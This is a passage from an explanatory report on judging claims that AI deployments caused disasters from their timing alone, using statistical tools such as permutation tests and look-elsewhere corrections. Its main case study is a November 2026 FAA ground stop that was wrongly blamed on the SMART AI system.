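Simmons and colleagues measured how much such freedom matters in psychology experiments. They simulated random data in which the treatment had no effect, starting with 20 observations in each group, and analysed the data in the different ways a researcher might try. They repeated this 15,000 times for each kind of flexibility and counted how often at least one analysis had a p-value below 0.05.

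| What the researcher is free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten more observations per group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for the participants' gender in different ways, or not at all | 11.7% |
| Run three versions of the treatment and leave one out if convenient | 12.6% |
| The first three of these together | 30.9% |
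| All four together | 60.7% |

The three tests in the top row produced a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests, because their measures are related. No single freedom raises the false-positive rate above 13%, but a researcher who uses all four is more likely than not to find an effect that doesn't exist.

To demonstrate this with real people, the three psychologists played music to 20 students. According to their dates of birth, the students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than those who heard an instrumental piece (p = 0.040). A song can't change anyone's date of birth, so the result was a false positive, even though the analysis used only accepted statistical methods.

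The figure of 60.7% is the simulated error rate for someone who uses all four freedoms when there is no effect. The share of published findings that are false also depends on how many researchers do this and how many of their hypotheses are true. Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) recalls that the original article shook psychology by suggesting that most published results could be false. The simulations do not establish this, nor do they show that 61% of claimed links between AI and disasters are false.

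Choices about how to clean the data can raise the false-positive rate before the analysis begins. Morís Fernández and Vadillo (2020), in *Flexibility in reaction time analysis*, ran simulations on real and artificial reaction times and found that combining several ways of preparing the data could easily raise the rate to 17%. In a study of disasters, researchers make a similar choice when they decide whether a break-in began on the day of the first suspicious login or the day of the theft.

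Medical researchers have a closer equivalent to searching for the best time window. To test whether patients with high levels of a substance in their tumours die sooner, they have to decide where "high" begins, just as the analyst of disasters has to decide where "soon after" ends. Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994), in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*, warned against using the data to choose this cutoff. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, complained that researchers publishing in the *British Journal of Cancer* were still doing so.

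In the method he describes, the researcher takes each measured level in turn as the dividing line, compares survival above and below it, and notes the p-value. They then keep the line with the lowest p-value, call it "optimal" and report that p-value as if there had been only one comparison.

The size of the error depends on how much of the range the researcher searches. If the search covers every dividing line in the middle 80% of a large group of patients, a standard approximation is:

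corrected p-value ≈ −1.63p(1 + 2.35 ln p)

Here p is the lowest p-value found, and ln is the natural logarithm. A reported 0.05 becomes about 0.49, so a substance that predicts nothing will pass the usual test nearly half the time. A reported 0.01 becomes 0.16, which is not significant either. Nearby dividing lines give similar results because moving the line slightly changes the group of only a few patients, but there are so many possible lines that the error is still large.

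An analyst who tries every window length on many disasters does the same thing with lags instead of tumour levels. The reassurance that nested windows offer for a single disaster no longer applies, because with many disasters the excess over the baseline can rise and fall as the window grows, and the analyst can stop wherever it peaks. The best windows in the simulations by Campos and colleagues exaggerated the risk in this way.

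### Random numbers on 11 September 2001

The Global Consciousness Project collects random numbers from devices around the world and looks for signs that they become less random when an event grips many people at once. In *Coherent Consciousness and Reduced Randomness*, Nelson, the project's director, reported that this happened on 11 September 2001, using data from devices in about 40 places. The main test covered 8:35 am to 12:45 pm New York time, beginning about ten minutes before the first plane hit the World Trade Center, and gave a p-value of 0.028.

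May and Spottiswoode, in *Global Consciousness Project*, reanalysed the data with other windows. They concluded that the chosen window happened to favour the claim. The result would not have been significant if the window had been a few minutes shorter or half an hour longer.

The two also found that the project's published account and its website contradicted each other about the correct procedure, so they ran the analysis both ways. The project later corrected the ambiguity. The number of planned tests is also uncertain, because Nelson counts two formal analyses in one version of the article's abstract and three in another.

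The sensitivity to the window is a weaker objection than it may seem, because a p-value of 0.028 is close to the usual limit and small changes will often push it over even when an effect is real. But the claim still depends on the window being the right one, and we know of no mechanism that would determine when an effect of mass emotion on random numbers should start or stop. For the grid, the engineers could at least justify a window by how long a line takes to fail.

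Other critics had different reasons for doubt. According to the podcast Skeptoid, Jeffrey Scargle of NASA's Ames Research Center examined the data and judged the strength of the results to be "low". His objections, as Skeptoid reports them, included the lack of blinding and a filter that the researchers had applied to the raw numbers.

Nelson said the formal tests followed a standard procedure for making predictions. Nobody could have chosen the window before the attacks, but in this kind of study a window chosen afterwards can still be fair, as long as the person choosing it has not looked at the random numbers. But in a timing test of an AI deployment, the data is the date of the disaster, so an analyst who has read the news already knows what result each possible window will give.

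### 5G and Covid-19

In early 2020, people began claiming that 5G mobile networks had caused Covid-19, citing timing as part of their evidence. China's phone companies launched commercial 5G in 50 cities, including Wuhan, on 1 November 2019, and the first known patients in Wuhan fell ill in December. The lag of about a month was real, and it looked suspicious.

The claim depends heavily on leaving cases out. The other 49 cities got 5G on the same day, but their outbreaks came only after the virus had spread from Wuhan. South Korea and parts of the United States had commercial 5G in April 2019, and the United Kingdom followed in May, yet none of them had a known outbreak that year. Iran had no commercial 5G network in early 2020 but had a severe epidemic.

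The window was flexible too. Nobody had proposed a way for radio waves to cause a viral infection after a month, so a lag of a week or half a year would have supported the claim equally well. 5G was also launching in many large cities at about the same time. If the disease had appeared in Seoul or Chicago instead of Wuhan, it would still have come soon after a local launch, and people could have made the same argument.

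Some people shared maps showing that places with 5G also had many infections. Phone companies built their first 5G networks in big cities, where infections that pass between people spread quickly, so 5G and infections would overlap even if neither affected the other.

Biological evidence refuted the claim that radio waves caused COVID-19, and counting matches had little to do with it. By January 2020, scientists had identified the virus and published its genetic sequence, and it was clear that infected people were passing it on. Radio waves cannot create or carry a virus. The claim still led arsonists to attack dozens of phone masts in Britain that spring.

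### Can anyone allege forking paths against any result?

A critic can always say that a researcher might have run a different analysis had the data been different, and the researcher cannot disprove this because those data never existed. If this objection were enough to dismiss a finding, any finding could be dismissed, and an AI company could use it to reject every link between its product and a disaster.

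Gelman and Loken argue that researchers who report a p-value can be criticised for what they would have done with different data, though they admit this may seem unfair. A p-value already makes a claim about other possible data, so anyone who reports one has to say how they would have analysed those data. Gelman and Loken expect three replies. Some researchers will concede that the evidence is weaker than they thought. Others will insist that they would have run exactly the same analysis on any data, in which case they could have registered the plan in advance. A few will say that of course the analysis depended on the data, because researchers should report what they found.

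Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with the last reply, and they stress that a finding can be true even if its p-value is worthless. But a researcher who gives this reply can no longer say that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, so the finding becomes a lead to follow up.

The objection is right that anyone can make a bare allegation. A critic should name the other choices, explain why the analyst would have found them natural, and estimate how much they raise the error rate. This is easy to do for the grid. The company's records contain three defensible dates, and accepting any of them raises the chance of a false positive from 3.8% to 9.1%, so the result is no longer significant.

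The same allegation does not undermine the finding on Hill's nickel workers, sixteen of whom died of lung cancer when national rates predicted about one. Chance would produce sixteen or more deaths about twice in 100 trillion tries. Even if the researchers had 6,912 possible analyses, as many as Carp counted for his brain scans, and each had that same small chance of producing such a result, the chance that at least one would do so would still be below one in a billion. Forking paths matter most when the effect is small, the data are few and the p-value is only just below the limit, as is the case for most claims about a single disaster.

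A pattern that nobody planned to look for can also be real. A statistician who reads Gelman's blog described cancer data in which the day of the week of the biopsy had a very strong effect. He could not have predicted this, but he found that the laboratory processed most tumours the next day, while those collected on a Friday stayed in the freezer until Monday. Someone could check that explanation without relying on the p-value. For an AI system, the logs might provide a similar explanation.

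A researcher can also answer a charge of selective reporting by publishing the results of all the reasonable analyses. In their study of share prices, Borri and colleagues tested whether the companies whose shares tend to rise with AI use gained more around major model releases than the companies at the other end of the scale. They report results for three time windows, each with five ways of allowing for other influences on prices. The difference is positive in all fifteen results but significant at the 5% level in only four. A reader who saw only one of those four would have thought the evidence stronger than it is, and a reader who saw only one of the other eleven would have thought it weaker.

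New data provide a harder test. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), a later version of Gelman and Loken's paper, describes how the psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large, significant link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as closer to black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study on a large new sample, with every step of the analysis fixed in advance. Their first estimate implied a 99% chance that the repeat would succeed, but the new p-value was 0.59.

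Nobody can repeat a disaster in this way. Someone who suspects an AI system because of one blackout can get new data only by deciding now how to define the exposure date and time window, then applying those definitions to later deployments.

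## What happened when the US flight stop of November 2026 was blamed on an AI rollout?

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, ordered a nationwide ground stop, so almost no flight could take off. Three days earlier it had announced that an AI planning system called SMART was going into use across the country, and people soon asked whether SMART had caused the stop. Investigators have since traced the failure to work on the FAA's communications network. Claims based on timing are seldom resolved this clearly, and the dates of both the AI rollout and the network upgrade are public.

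### The rollout of SMART

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced on 22 June that Air Space Intelligence (ASI) would supply it, along with new software for the command centre that manages air traffic nationwide. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* reported that the contract was worth $875 million over 12 years and that airlines privately doubted whether the system could be ready by autumn.

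The system combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict where congestion will form. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists in Washington study the output and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to individual control facilities. Managers at each facility decide whether to follow them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

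On 21 September the FAA began using SMART at the three Washington-area airports, in what FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* calls a limited mode. In October the agency extended the system to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). On 4 November, facilities around Atlanta accepted 50 of SMART's 58 recommendations, by Delta Air Lines' count. On 10 November the FAA announced SMART's expansion to all 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic.

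Some people already distrusted SMART before the ground stop. On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the rollout until it answered questions about safety and training. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. If that evaluation began when SMART was first used in Washington, it would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA announced the nationwide expansion after 50 days. On 13 October, according to the Nashville station WTVF, House Democrats requested an audit of the software, partly because they feared the AI might invent safety-critical information.

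### Suspicion and denial

The trouble on 13 November began around 3:30 pm Eastern time, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. International Business Times UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* reports that the FAA issued the ground stop at 3:54 pm and lifted it at 8:15 pm.

News reports give the length of the stop as about four hours, four and a half hours, or about five hours. The order lasted four hours and 21 minutes, but counting from the first trouble adds 24 minutes, which may explain the longer figures.

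Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* reported that speculation quickly centred on the FAA's new AI tools. The same day, ASI denied any connection to SMART, its other products or its "integration with FAA and ATC" (air traffic control), in a statement quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on Friday that nothing indicated a link to the new system, and the heads of the Transportation Department and the FAA repeated this on Saturday.

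ASI and the FAA both had an interest in protecting SMART, so their denials were not strong evidence on their own. The denials also came before officials had identified the fault. AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said on the same Saturday, "We haven't determined what the fault was". But officials can sometimes rule out one cause before they fully understand the real one. By Saturday they knew that the network had stabilized after technicians cut off two remote sites, neither of which was the office near Washington where SMART is based.

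It was always hard to see how SMART could have caused the failure. The failure disrupted radio communications and radar feeds, whereas SMART recommends routes and times. A bad recommendation might delay flights or send them towards a storm, but it would not make a radar picture flicker. A better hypothesis would have been that SMART's demand for data had overloaded the network. That was at least possible on 13 November, and engineers could test it by tracing the excess traffic to its source.

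### What the investigators found

Most of the evidence concerns two pieces of equipment. L3Harris, the contractor that operates the FAA's communications network, was replacing a copper line with fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. After a technician switched on a new device there, 1,000 connection attempts flooded the network every four to five seconds. This made older equipment unstable and affected 17 of the 22 centres.

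The second device was at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced the equipment about three weeks earlier. Duffy said the Texas equipment also began flooding the network when the technician activated the Arkansas device. AviationPros' *Texas Router Installed by L3Harris Probed in FAA Ground Stop Investigation* quotes an FAA statement that the network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both sites. Removing the suspected source and seeing the trouble stop is much better evidence of the cause than the order of events.

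On 30 November L3Harris blamed the stop on an incompatibility between two types of router. It found that a "recent copper-to-fibre upgrade of a telecom circuit" had compounded the problem, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. L3Harris also said it had asked the router manufacturer to change its software.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford put more of the blame on the installation when he testified to Congress the next day. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, Bedford said an L3Harris technician tried to install the device on 21 October, failed, and suspended the work. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware that the main fibre line had a fault, which kept the device from configuring properly. He forced the change through, which flooded the backup copper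 line with signals. Bedford was describing a preliminary analysis that the FAA was still evaluating.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose subsidiary Juniper Networks made the new device, disputes that its product failed. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, said the device was a "Circuit to Packet" platform, not a router. Such platforms let old and new parts of a network exchange data. He also said L3Harris had turned on multicasting, which sends the same data to many receivers, although the device did not need it for this job, according to AVweb.

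According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026), HPE also said on 1 December that nobody had asked it to update its software. Both this and L3Harris's statement can be true only if L3Harris had asked another manufacturer. Cisco, which made the older routers, has not commented.

A day later Duffy complained to a Senate subcommittee that L3Harris had refused to hand over its logs. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* also reports that the FAA had been unable to interview the technician. Without the logs and the interview, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fault lay with the device, its settings or the man who installed it.

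The dispute leaves little doubt that SMART was not to blame, however. L3Harris and HPE would both have benefited from blaming somebody else's software, especially after their shares fell by 3.3% and 4.5% on 16 November (Khaleej Times, *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding*, 2026), but neither company mentioned SMART in its published explanation. Their accounts are better evidence than the denials from the FAA and ASI, because the two companies had no reason to protect SMART.

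### Two recent changes with seven dates

The AI rollout and the network upgrade both give several possible exposure dates.

| Change | Date in 2026 | Days before the ground stop |
|---|---|---|
| FAA announces the SMART contract | 22 June | 144 |
| First use of SMART, around Washington | 21 September | 53 |
| SMART reaches Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville | October, no day given | 13 to 43 |
| FAA announces SMART for all 22 centres | 10 November | 3 |
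| First attempt to install the El Dorado device | 21 October | 23 |
| L3Harris replaces the Amarillo equipment | About three weeks before the stop | About 21 |
| Technician activates the El Dorado device | 13 November | 0 |

Only the last SMART date is strikingly close to the failure. Few people would have linked a contract signed in June to a failure in November, and a gap of 53 days is not much more suggestive. Choosing 10 November was still defensible, under the rule that exposure begins when the system could first cause the harm, because a centre that first received SMART's advice in the nationwide expansion was not exposed in September.

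10 November may not be the right exposure date for every centre. Outlook India reports that the FAA announced the expansion that day, while WTVF reports that the expansion itself took place then. Any centre that began using SMART later would have been exposed for less than three days before the stop, or not at all.

People were right to suspect a recent change, because one did cause the failure. But the ground stop came soon after both changes, so people could not tell from the order of events which one was responsible. Most of the public had heard of SMART, the AI system the government had promoted since June, but hardly anyone outside the FAA and its contractors knew about the work in El Dorado. On the first evening, SMART was therefore the only recent change most people could name.

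The shorter lag of the El Dorado work does not establish the cause of the stop either. On 21 September, the day SMART first went into use, a communications failure forced the FAA to pause flights at major airports in the Northeast. Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that communications failed because a circuit had blown at a control facility in Philadelphia and an Amtrak construction crew had accidentally cut the backup line in New Jersey. The lag from SMART's launch was zero days, but SMART was not in use at the airports where flights stopped.

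The three-day gap seems much less likely to be a coincidence if the analyst counts only nationwide stops. There had been two others in about 25 years, on 11 September 2001 and in 2023. At that rate, the chance of a nationwide stop in any given three-day period is about 0.07%, or one in 1,500. By the usual convention, a p-value that low would make the false link between SMART and the ground stop highly significant.

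But the public would probably have accepted other events as evidence against SMART, including long regional stops, which happen more often. In September 2025, a year before the FAA first used SMART, communications failures halted flights at both of Dallas's main airports for about five hours, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. The one in 1,500 figure leaves out such events and SMART's other rollout dates. Month-long windows from the September, October and November rollouts would together cover at least 70 of the 80 days from 21 September to 9 December.

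### The 68 devices that caused no ground stop

WPXI (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that 68 devices of the same model, installed by L3Harris, were already running when the one in El Dorado set off the flood. Someone who looked only at El Dorado would see a device go live and the network fail on the same day, but would miss the 68 earlier installations that did not stop the country's flights.

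Installations like these are exposures without a disaster, and they have to be counted because each was another opportunity for a coincidence. If a nationwide stop had happened by chance on the day L3Harris activated the thirtieth device, people would have suspected that device. The next table uses the rate of two earlier stops in 25 years and assumes that each installation happened on a separate day.

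| Exposures that the analyst counts | Chance that a coincidental nationwide stop falls on one of those days |
|---|---|
| The El Dorado device alone | 0.02% |
| All 69 devices of that model | 1.5% |
| 2,000 similar upgrades of any model | 35% |

The last row matters because L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. A ground stop on the day of one upgrade is unremarkable if an analyst counts all of them, but harder to dismiss as coincidence if the analyst counts only upgrades involving this model of device. Both choices are reasonable, and before investigators knew what had gone wrong, nobody could say whether the model mattered.

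The number of devices also depends on what counts as an exposure. L3Harris told lawmakers that it had installed 400 upgraded routers but only 69 were operational. The other 331 could hardly have flooded the network, so they should not count as exposures that passed without incident, even though counting them would make the programme look safer.

A record of 68 installations without trouble did not clear the device in El Dorado. That record put the average risk of a nationwide stop at about one in 69 installations, but the El Dorado installation had a faulty fibre line and a change that the technician forced through. The Amarillo equipment was presumably one of the 68, and it had run for about three weeks before it contributed to the flood. An analyst who checked it after two weeks would have recorded it as harmless.

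The three-day gap leaves out SMART's earlier use, during which there was no nationwide stop. If each of the first four regions counts as one centre, SMART had been in use for 80 to 170 centre-days before 10 November (a centre-day is one centre using the system for one day). The range is wide because the date of the October expansion is uncertain. Use at all 22 centres would have added at most 66 centre-days in the three days after the announcement, so most of SMART's operation, measured this way, came before 10 November. This would not rule out a fault that appears only when every centre uses the system at once, but it weakens the impression that SMART failed almost as soon as the FAA switched it on.

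### Five outages in five days

By Monday 16 November, people were discussing the ground stop as one of several failures at big organisations within a few days. Some thought the failures had to have a common cause.

| Start of outage | Organisation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft (Outlook, Teams and other services) | A software defect, extra traffic after a network change, and reduced server capacity |
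| 13 November | Workday (payroll and personnel software) | A test of backup systems that unexpectedly connected to live databases |
| 13 November | FAA | The flood of data from the new network equipment |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software release that slowed some transactions |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A system outage; pilots reported trouble with the system that calculates an aircraft's final weight |

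United said what stopped working but not why. The other four explanations describe different faults in unrelated systems. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI agents as causes, and said that an earlier update had introduced its defect, which went unnoticed for months. The outage of 12 November therefore came months after the update but much sooner after the network change that helped to expose the defect.

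Mullin discussed the outages with the Fox News host Sean Hannity that Monday. He said, "I don't always believe in coincidences until I'm proven wrong," according to International Business Times UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026). A statistical test instead assumes that events are unrelated until the data suggest otherwise. Mullin's approach would require sceptics to prove that events are unrelated, which is much harder than finding something they have in common.

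Mullin also reported that CISA, the federal cyberdefense agency, had told him the outages were "all individually unrelated". An unnamed technology contact, however, had suggested to him that AI programs able to write and repair their own code were overwhelming older systems. Mullin said this made sense to him because he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack. But ruling out an attack does not point to AI, because bad installations, software bugs and failed tests could also have caused the outages. Officials had already linked the ground stop to work on the FAA's network.

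The theory's deeper problem was that Mullin did not name an AI program, a company that had deployed one, or a date when it began to affect the failed systems. Without an exposure date, no one can measure the lag between exposure and failure. An AI tool could have written some of the code in JPMorgan's software release, for example, but someone would have to check the bank's development records to find out, because the date of the outage doesn't show whether one did.

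People chose which outages to group together only after they had happened. Hannity spoke of five consecutive issues. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Series of recent outages, disruptions concerning Georgians* includes Workday, but Outlook India and The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin's Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories* leave it out. Nobody had decided beforehand how many customers an outage must affect to belong on the list, or that the list should cover five days. The list starts with Microsoft's failure and ends with those at JPMorgan and United because those were the failures people had noticed.

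Chance can easily produce such clusters. Suppose, for illustration, that outages big enough for the national news happen independently of one another, at an average of three every ten days. The chance of five or more in a particular five-day period is about 1.9%. But a year contains 73 separate five-day periods, and the chance that at least one of them has five or more outages is about 75%. The chance is higher still if the five days can start at any time, as they could in November. Journalists may also be more likely to report a bank's technical trouble in the week after a nationwide ground stop, which would make the cluster look larger.

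Some coincidences in the group were even closer in time than SMART's expansion and the ground stop, which were three days apart. According to International Business Times Australia's *Workday Down?*, users began reporting Workday's failure at about 3:45 pm Eastern time on 13 November, 15 minutes after the FAA's trouble started. One company was testing its backups while a technician in Arkansas was dealing with a faulty fibre line, and the two jobs were unrelated.

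## How can a timing test be designed so that its result can be trusted?

Before the US flight stop, nobody had written down which AI rollouts and outages would count as a match, or how soon after a rollout the outage had to occur, so people could only argue about SMART in hindsight. Timing gives better evidence when researchers study many deployments and disasters and choose their method before they compare the dates. If they have to search for a date or window that fits, they can still calculate how often a search of that size would succeed by chance.

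### What to write down before seeing the data

A protocol is a written plan of an analysis. For a timing test, it has to fix the route from the AI system to the harm, the rule for choosing exposure dates, the time window, the definition of the disasters, and the records that will supply the dates. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether AI assistants cause blackouts at 60 grid companies, which will switch them on at different times in 2027 and 2028. A short protocol might look like this:

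| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Route | Control-room staff follow a bad recommendation and overload a line |
| Exposure date | At each company, the first day on which staff with authority to move power receive recommendations |
| Time window | Days 1 to 14, because two weeks contain nearly every ordinary pattern of demand |
| Disasters | Every blackout that begins in 2027 or 2028 and cuts off at least 50,000 customers for an hour or more |
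| Source of dates | Access logs for the exposure; the regulator's outage register, as it stands on 31 January 2029, for the onset |
| Unclear cases | An engineer who has not seen the exposure dates decides |
| Main test | Blackouts inside the windows, compared with the same companies' other days and adjusted for the season; 5% limit |
| Anything else | Allowed, but labelled as exploratory |

The threshold of 50,000 customers prevents a later argument over whether a blackout in one small town counts. The protocol fixes the date of the outage register because officials revise such records, and an analyst who can choose between versions has another way to influence the result. The researchers should file the protocol with a public registry that date-stamps it. If they have to depart from it, perhaps because a company loses its logs, they can report the result with and without the change.

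The researchers should also calculate how likely the test is to detect a real effect. If each company has one such blackout a year, about 2.3 blackouts on average will fall inside the 60 windows by chance, and six or more would be statistically significant. If the assistants triple the rate for those two weeks, the researchers will see six or more about 69% of the time. A regulator who thinks that is too low can add companies before the study starts.

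The same calculation can show that a test isn't worth running. With twelve major model releases a year at random times, 60-day windows would cover 86% of the calendar, so most disasters would fall inside one by chance. The grid study avoids this problem because the assistants reach different companies on different days. Each company's window covers only 14 of its 731 days, and the companies still waiting for an assistant show the effect of a bad winter without one.

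### Letting the data choose the window

Sometimes nobody knows enough about the route from deployment to disaster to choose a time window. Vaccine researchers often face a similar problem because trials before approval are usually too small to show when a rare side effect appears. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2011) proposed a way to estimate the window from the data in *Identifying optimal risk windows for self-controlled case series studies of vaccine safety*. They calculate the ratio of the illness rate inside the window to the rate outside it, and repeat this for many window lengths.

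In theory, the right window length is the one with the highest ratio, but a very short window contains few cases, so its ratio can be high by chance. Xu and colleagues therefore also check whether the ratio rises in a straight line when plotted against 1 divided by the average time at risk, which it does only when the window is longer than the true period of risk. The dilution formula for AI deployments has the same property. If the rate rises fivefold for seven days, the measured ratio is 1 + 28/W for any window W of seven days or more. At three days the line would give a ratio of 10.3, but with a year of observation the measured ratio is only 4.8, so the true period must be longer than three days.

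This helps to find a window, but choosing a window for its high ratio still exaggerates the result. A scan statistic deals with this by testing the search as a whole. *A scan statistic for identifying optimal risk windows in vaccine safety studies* (2013), a follow-up from Xu's group, developed one that adjusts for age and season in studies that compare people with themselves.

The procedure is easiest to follow on the invented case of 50 blackouts at companies that each switched on an assistant during the year. The analyst lists every window the search may use and gives each a score:

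score = c ln(c/e) + (N − c) ln((N − c)/(N − e))

Here N is the total number of blackouts, c is the number inside the window, and e is the number expected there by chance. The score measures how much better a raised rate inside the window fits the data than a constant rate all year does. Windows with fewer blackouts than expected score zero because the analyst is looking for harm.

| Window after switch-on | Blackouts inside | Expected by chance | Score |
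|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4 | 0.96 | 2.77 |
| 10 days | 5 | 1.37 | 2.98 |
| 14 days | 6 | 1.92 | 2.94 |
| 28 days | 9 | 3.84 | 2.81 |

The ten-day window has the highest score, 2.98. Tested alone, it would have a p-value of 1.2%. To correct for picking the best of several windows, a computer scatters the 50 blackouts at random over the year, repeats the whole search and records the best score from any window. It does this 999 times. If 70 of the random sets have a best score of 2.98 or more, the corrected p-value is (70 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 7.1%. The 1 added to each number counts the real data, which would be just another random set if the assistants were harmless.

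*Kawasaki disease and 13-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccination among young children* tested whether the vaccine was linked to Kawasaki disease, which inflames the blood vessels, mostly in small children. The researchers took 91 confirmed cases from the 56 days after vaccination and scanned every window between one and 28 days long for a cluster of cases. With 1,190 windows, at least one was almost bound to show a suspicious cluster by chance. The method corrected for this, and the study found no link.

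Researchers can search over kinds of harm and time windows together. *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials* describes a scan that varies the window while working through a tree of diagnoses, from broad groups to single conditions. For AI systems, the tree might run from all outages to telecoms outages to router failures. Researchers still have to set the rules for varying the window beforehand, because the computer can repeat only a search that someone has defined.

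### Looking elsewhere

Physicists have the same problem when they look for a new particle whose mass they don't know. They scan a range of masses for a bump in the data, and the more masses they scan, the more likely they are to find a bump that is only noise. They call this the look-elsewhere effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) distinguishes the local p-value, which is the chance that noise alone would produce a bump at least as significant at that particular mass, from the global p-value, which is the chance that it would produce one anywhere in the range. For the blackouts, 1.2% is a local p-value and 7.1% is a global one.

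Rerunning a search on simulated data can take a lot of computing. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) describes a method that needs far fewer simulations. It estimates how often random noise would cross a given level of evidence as the scan moves along the range. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one, so for the blackouts it is about six.

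Guessing the factor is risky. In 2021 some physicists claimed evidence of a particle with a mass of around 151 GeV and multiplied their local p-value by 5 to allow for their search. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) calculated the factor and got about 12. It also pointed out that a global figure should include "every test that would have been performed were the data different", which nobody could know without the claimants' analysis plan. This is the forking-paths problem again, and even a good calculation can't correct for choices that the researchers never recorded.

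It is also not obvious how far "elsewhere" extends. Grosso and colleagues imagine a student with one analysis, the head of a search programme, the spokesperson of an experiment and the director of the laboratory. Each sees more searches than the last, so a bump that excites the student may look ordinary to the director. Physicists usually correct only for the range in the published analysis. Their standard for a discovery is strict enough to allow for the other searches, since it requires a result so extreme that chance alone would produce one at least as extreme with a probability of only about one in 3.5 million.

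The physicists' standard is too strict for a study of AI and disasters. If the windows cover 23% of the year, as in the example below, even eleven matches out of eleven disasters would only just meet it. It is more practical to follow the physicists' other recommendation and state which "elsewhere" the correction covers. For example, a study could state that its correction covers "twelve releases by five developers, and all hospital break-ins in 2027". A reader who knows that the same team also looked at blackouts and bank failures can then apply a larger correction.

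Someone who repeats the test after every new disaster and stops when it becomes significant also has many chances of a false positive, which physicists call the "look-elsewhen" effect. Grosso and colleagues recommend e-values here because researchers can check them at any time. An e-value works like the winnings from a series of bets at fair odds. Suppose the windows cover 23% of the year and a researcher bets as if half of all disasters fall inside them. Each disaster inside a window multiplies the stake by 0.50/0.23, or 2.17, and each one outside multiplies it by 0.50/0.77, or 0.65. If the first disaster falls outside and the next four fall inside, the stake has grown to 14.5 times its original size. If the AI systems are harmless, the chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake is at most 5%, however long the betting continues, so 14.5 is not quite enough to be significant at the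 5% level.

### Shifting the release calendar

Physicists can simulate what their detectors would record if there were no new particle, but nobody has a comparably good model of when AI companies release products or when disasters happen. A permutation test doesn't need one, because it keeps the real release and disaster dates and breaks only the connection between them.

Suppose there are twelve releases in a year, and the seven-day windows after them don't overlap. The windows cover 84 of 365 days, or 23%. Five disasters happen, and four of them fall inside a window. If disasters happen at random times, the chance that at least four of the five fall inside a window is about 1.1%, which looks like strong evidence.

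But suppose the analyst tried three exposure dates for each release, two window lengths and two lists of disasters, and this was the best of the twelve specifications. If the twelve were independent, the chance that at least one would do this well is 1 − (1 − 0.0114)^12, or about 13%. Simply multiplying 1.14% by twelve gives 13.7%, which is the most it could be however the specifications are related. Since they share dates and disasters, the true figure is probably lower, and a permutation test can estimate it:

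1. Run all twelve specifications on the real dates and note the lowest p-value, here 1.1%.
2. Move every exposure date forward by the same random number of days. Dates that pass 31 December continue from 1 January. Leave the disasters where they are.
3. Run all twelve specifications on the shifted calendar and note the lowest p-value, whichever specification produces it.
4. Repeat with other shifts. A year has only 364 of them, so a computer can try them all.
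5. Count the positions, including the real one, where the lowest p-value is 1.1% or less, and divide by 365.

If 32 of the 365 positions do at least as well as the real calendar, the corrected p-value is 8.8%. The overlap between specifications makes the correction smaller, but the result is no longer significant.

The test should shift all the release dates by the same amount rather than draw new ones. Developers release models in bunches, and each model's internal, limited and general releases follow in order. A common shift preserves both patterns. It also leaves any clusters of disasters intact, so several hospital disasters in the same fortnight aren't counted as independent events.

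Shifting the release calendar assumes that its real position is no more likely than any other. This fails if releases and disasters both become more frequent during the year, as they may with AI. Moving the crowded autumn releases into the quiet spring would then produce too few matches, and the real calendar would seem to match the disasters unusually well even if the releases had no effect. Limiting the shifts to a few weeks in either direction can reduce this problem. If weekdays matter, because companies rarely release models on Sundays, the shifts should be in whole weeks. That leaves only 52 positions in a year, so one year of data can never give a p-value below 1.9%, and a study would need several years of data to go lower.

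### Publishing all the results

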